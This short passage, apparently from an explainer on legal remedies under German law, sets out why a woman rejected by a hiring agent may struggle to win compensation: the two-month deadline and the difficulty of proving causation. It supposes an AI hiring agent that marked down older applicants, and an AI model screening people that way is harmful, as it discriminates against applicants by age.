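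The woman would still have to bring her own claim. In Germany, her two-month deadline for demanding compensation might pass before the equality body got its test. Even if the test proved that the agent marked down older people, it wouldn't show that she would have got the job without the bias, so German law could cap her compensation.
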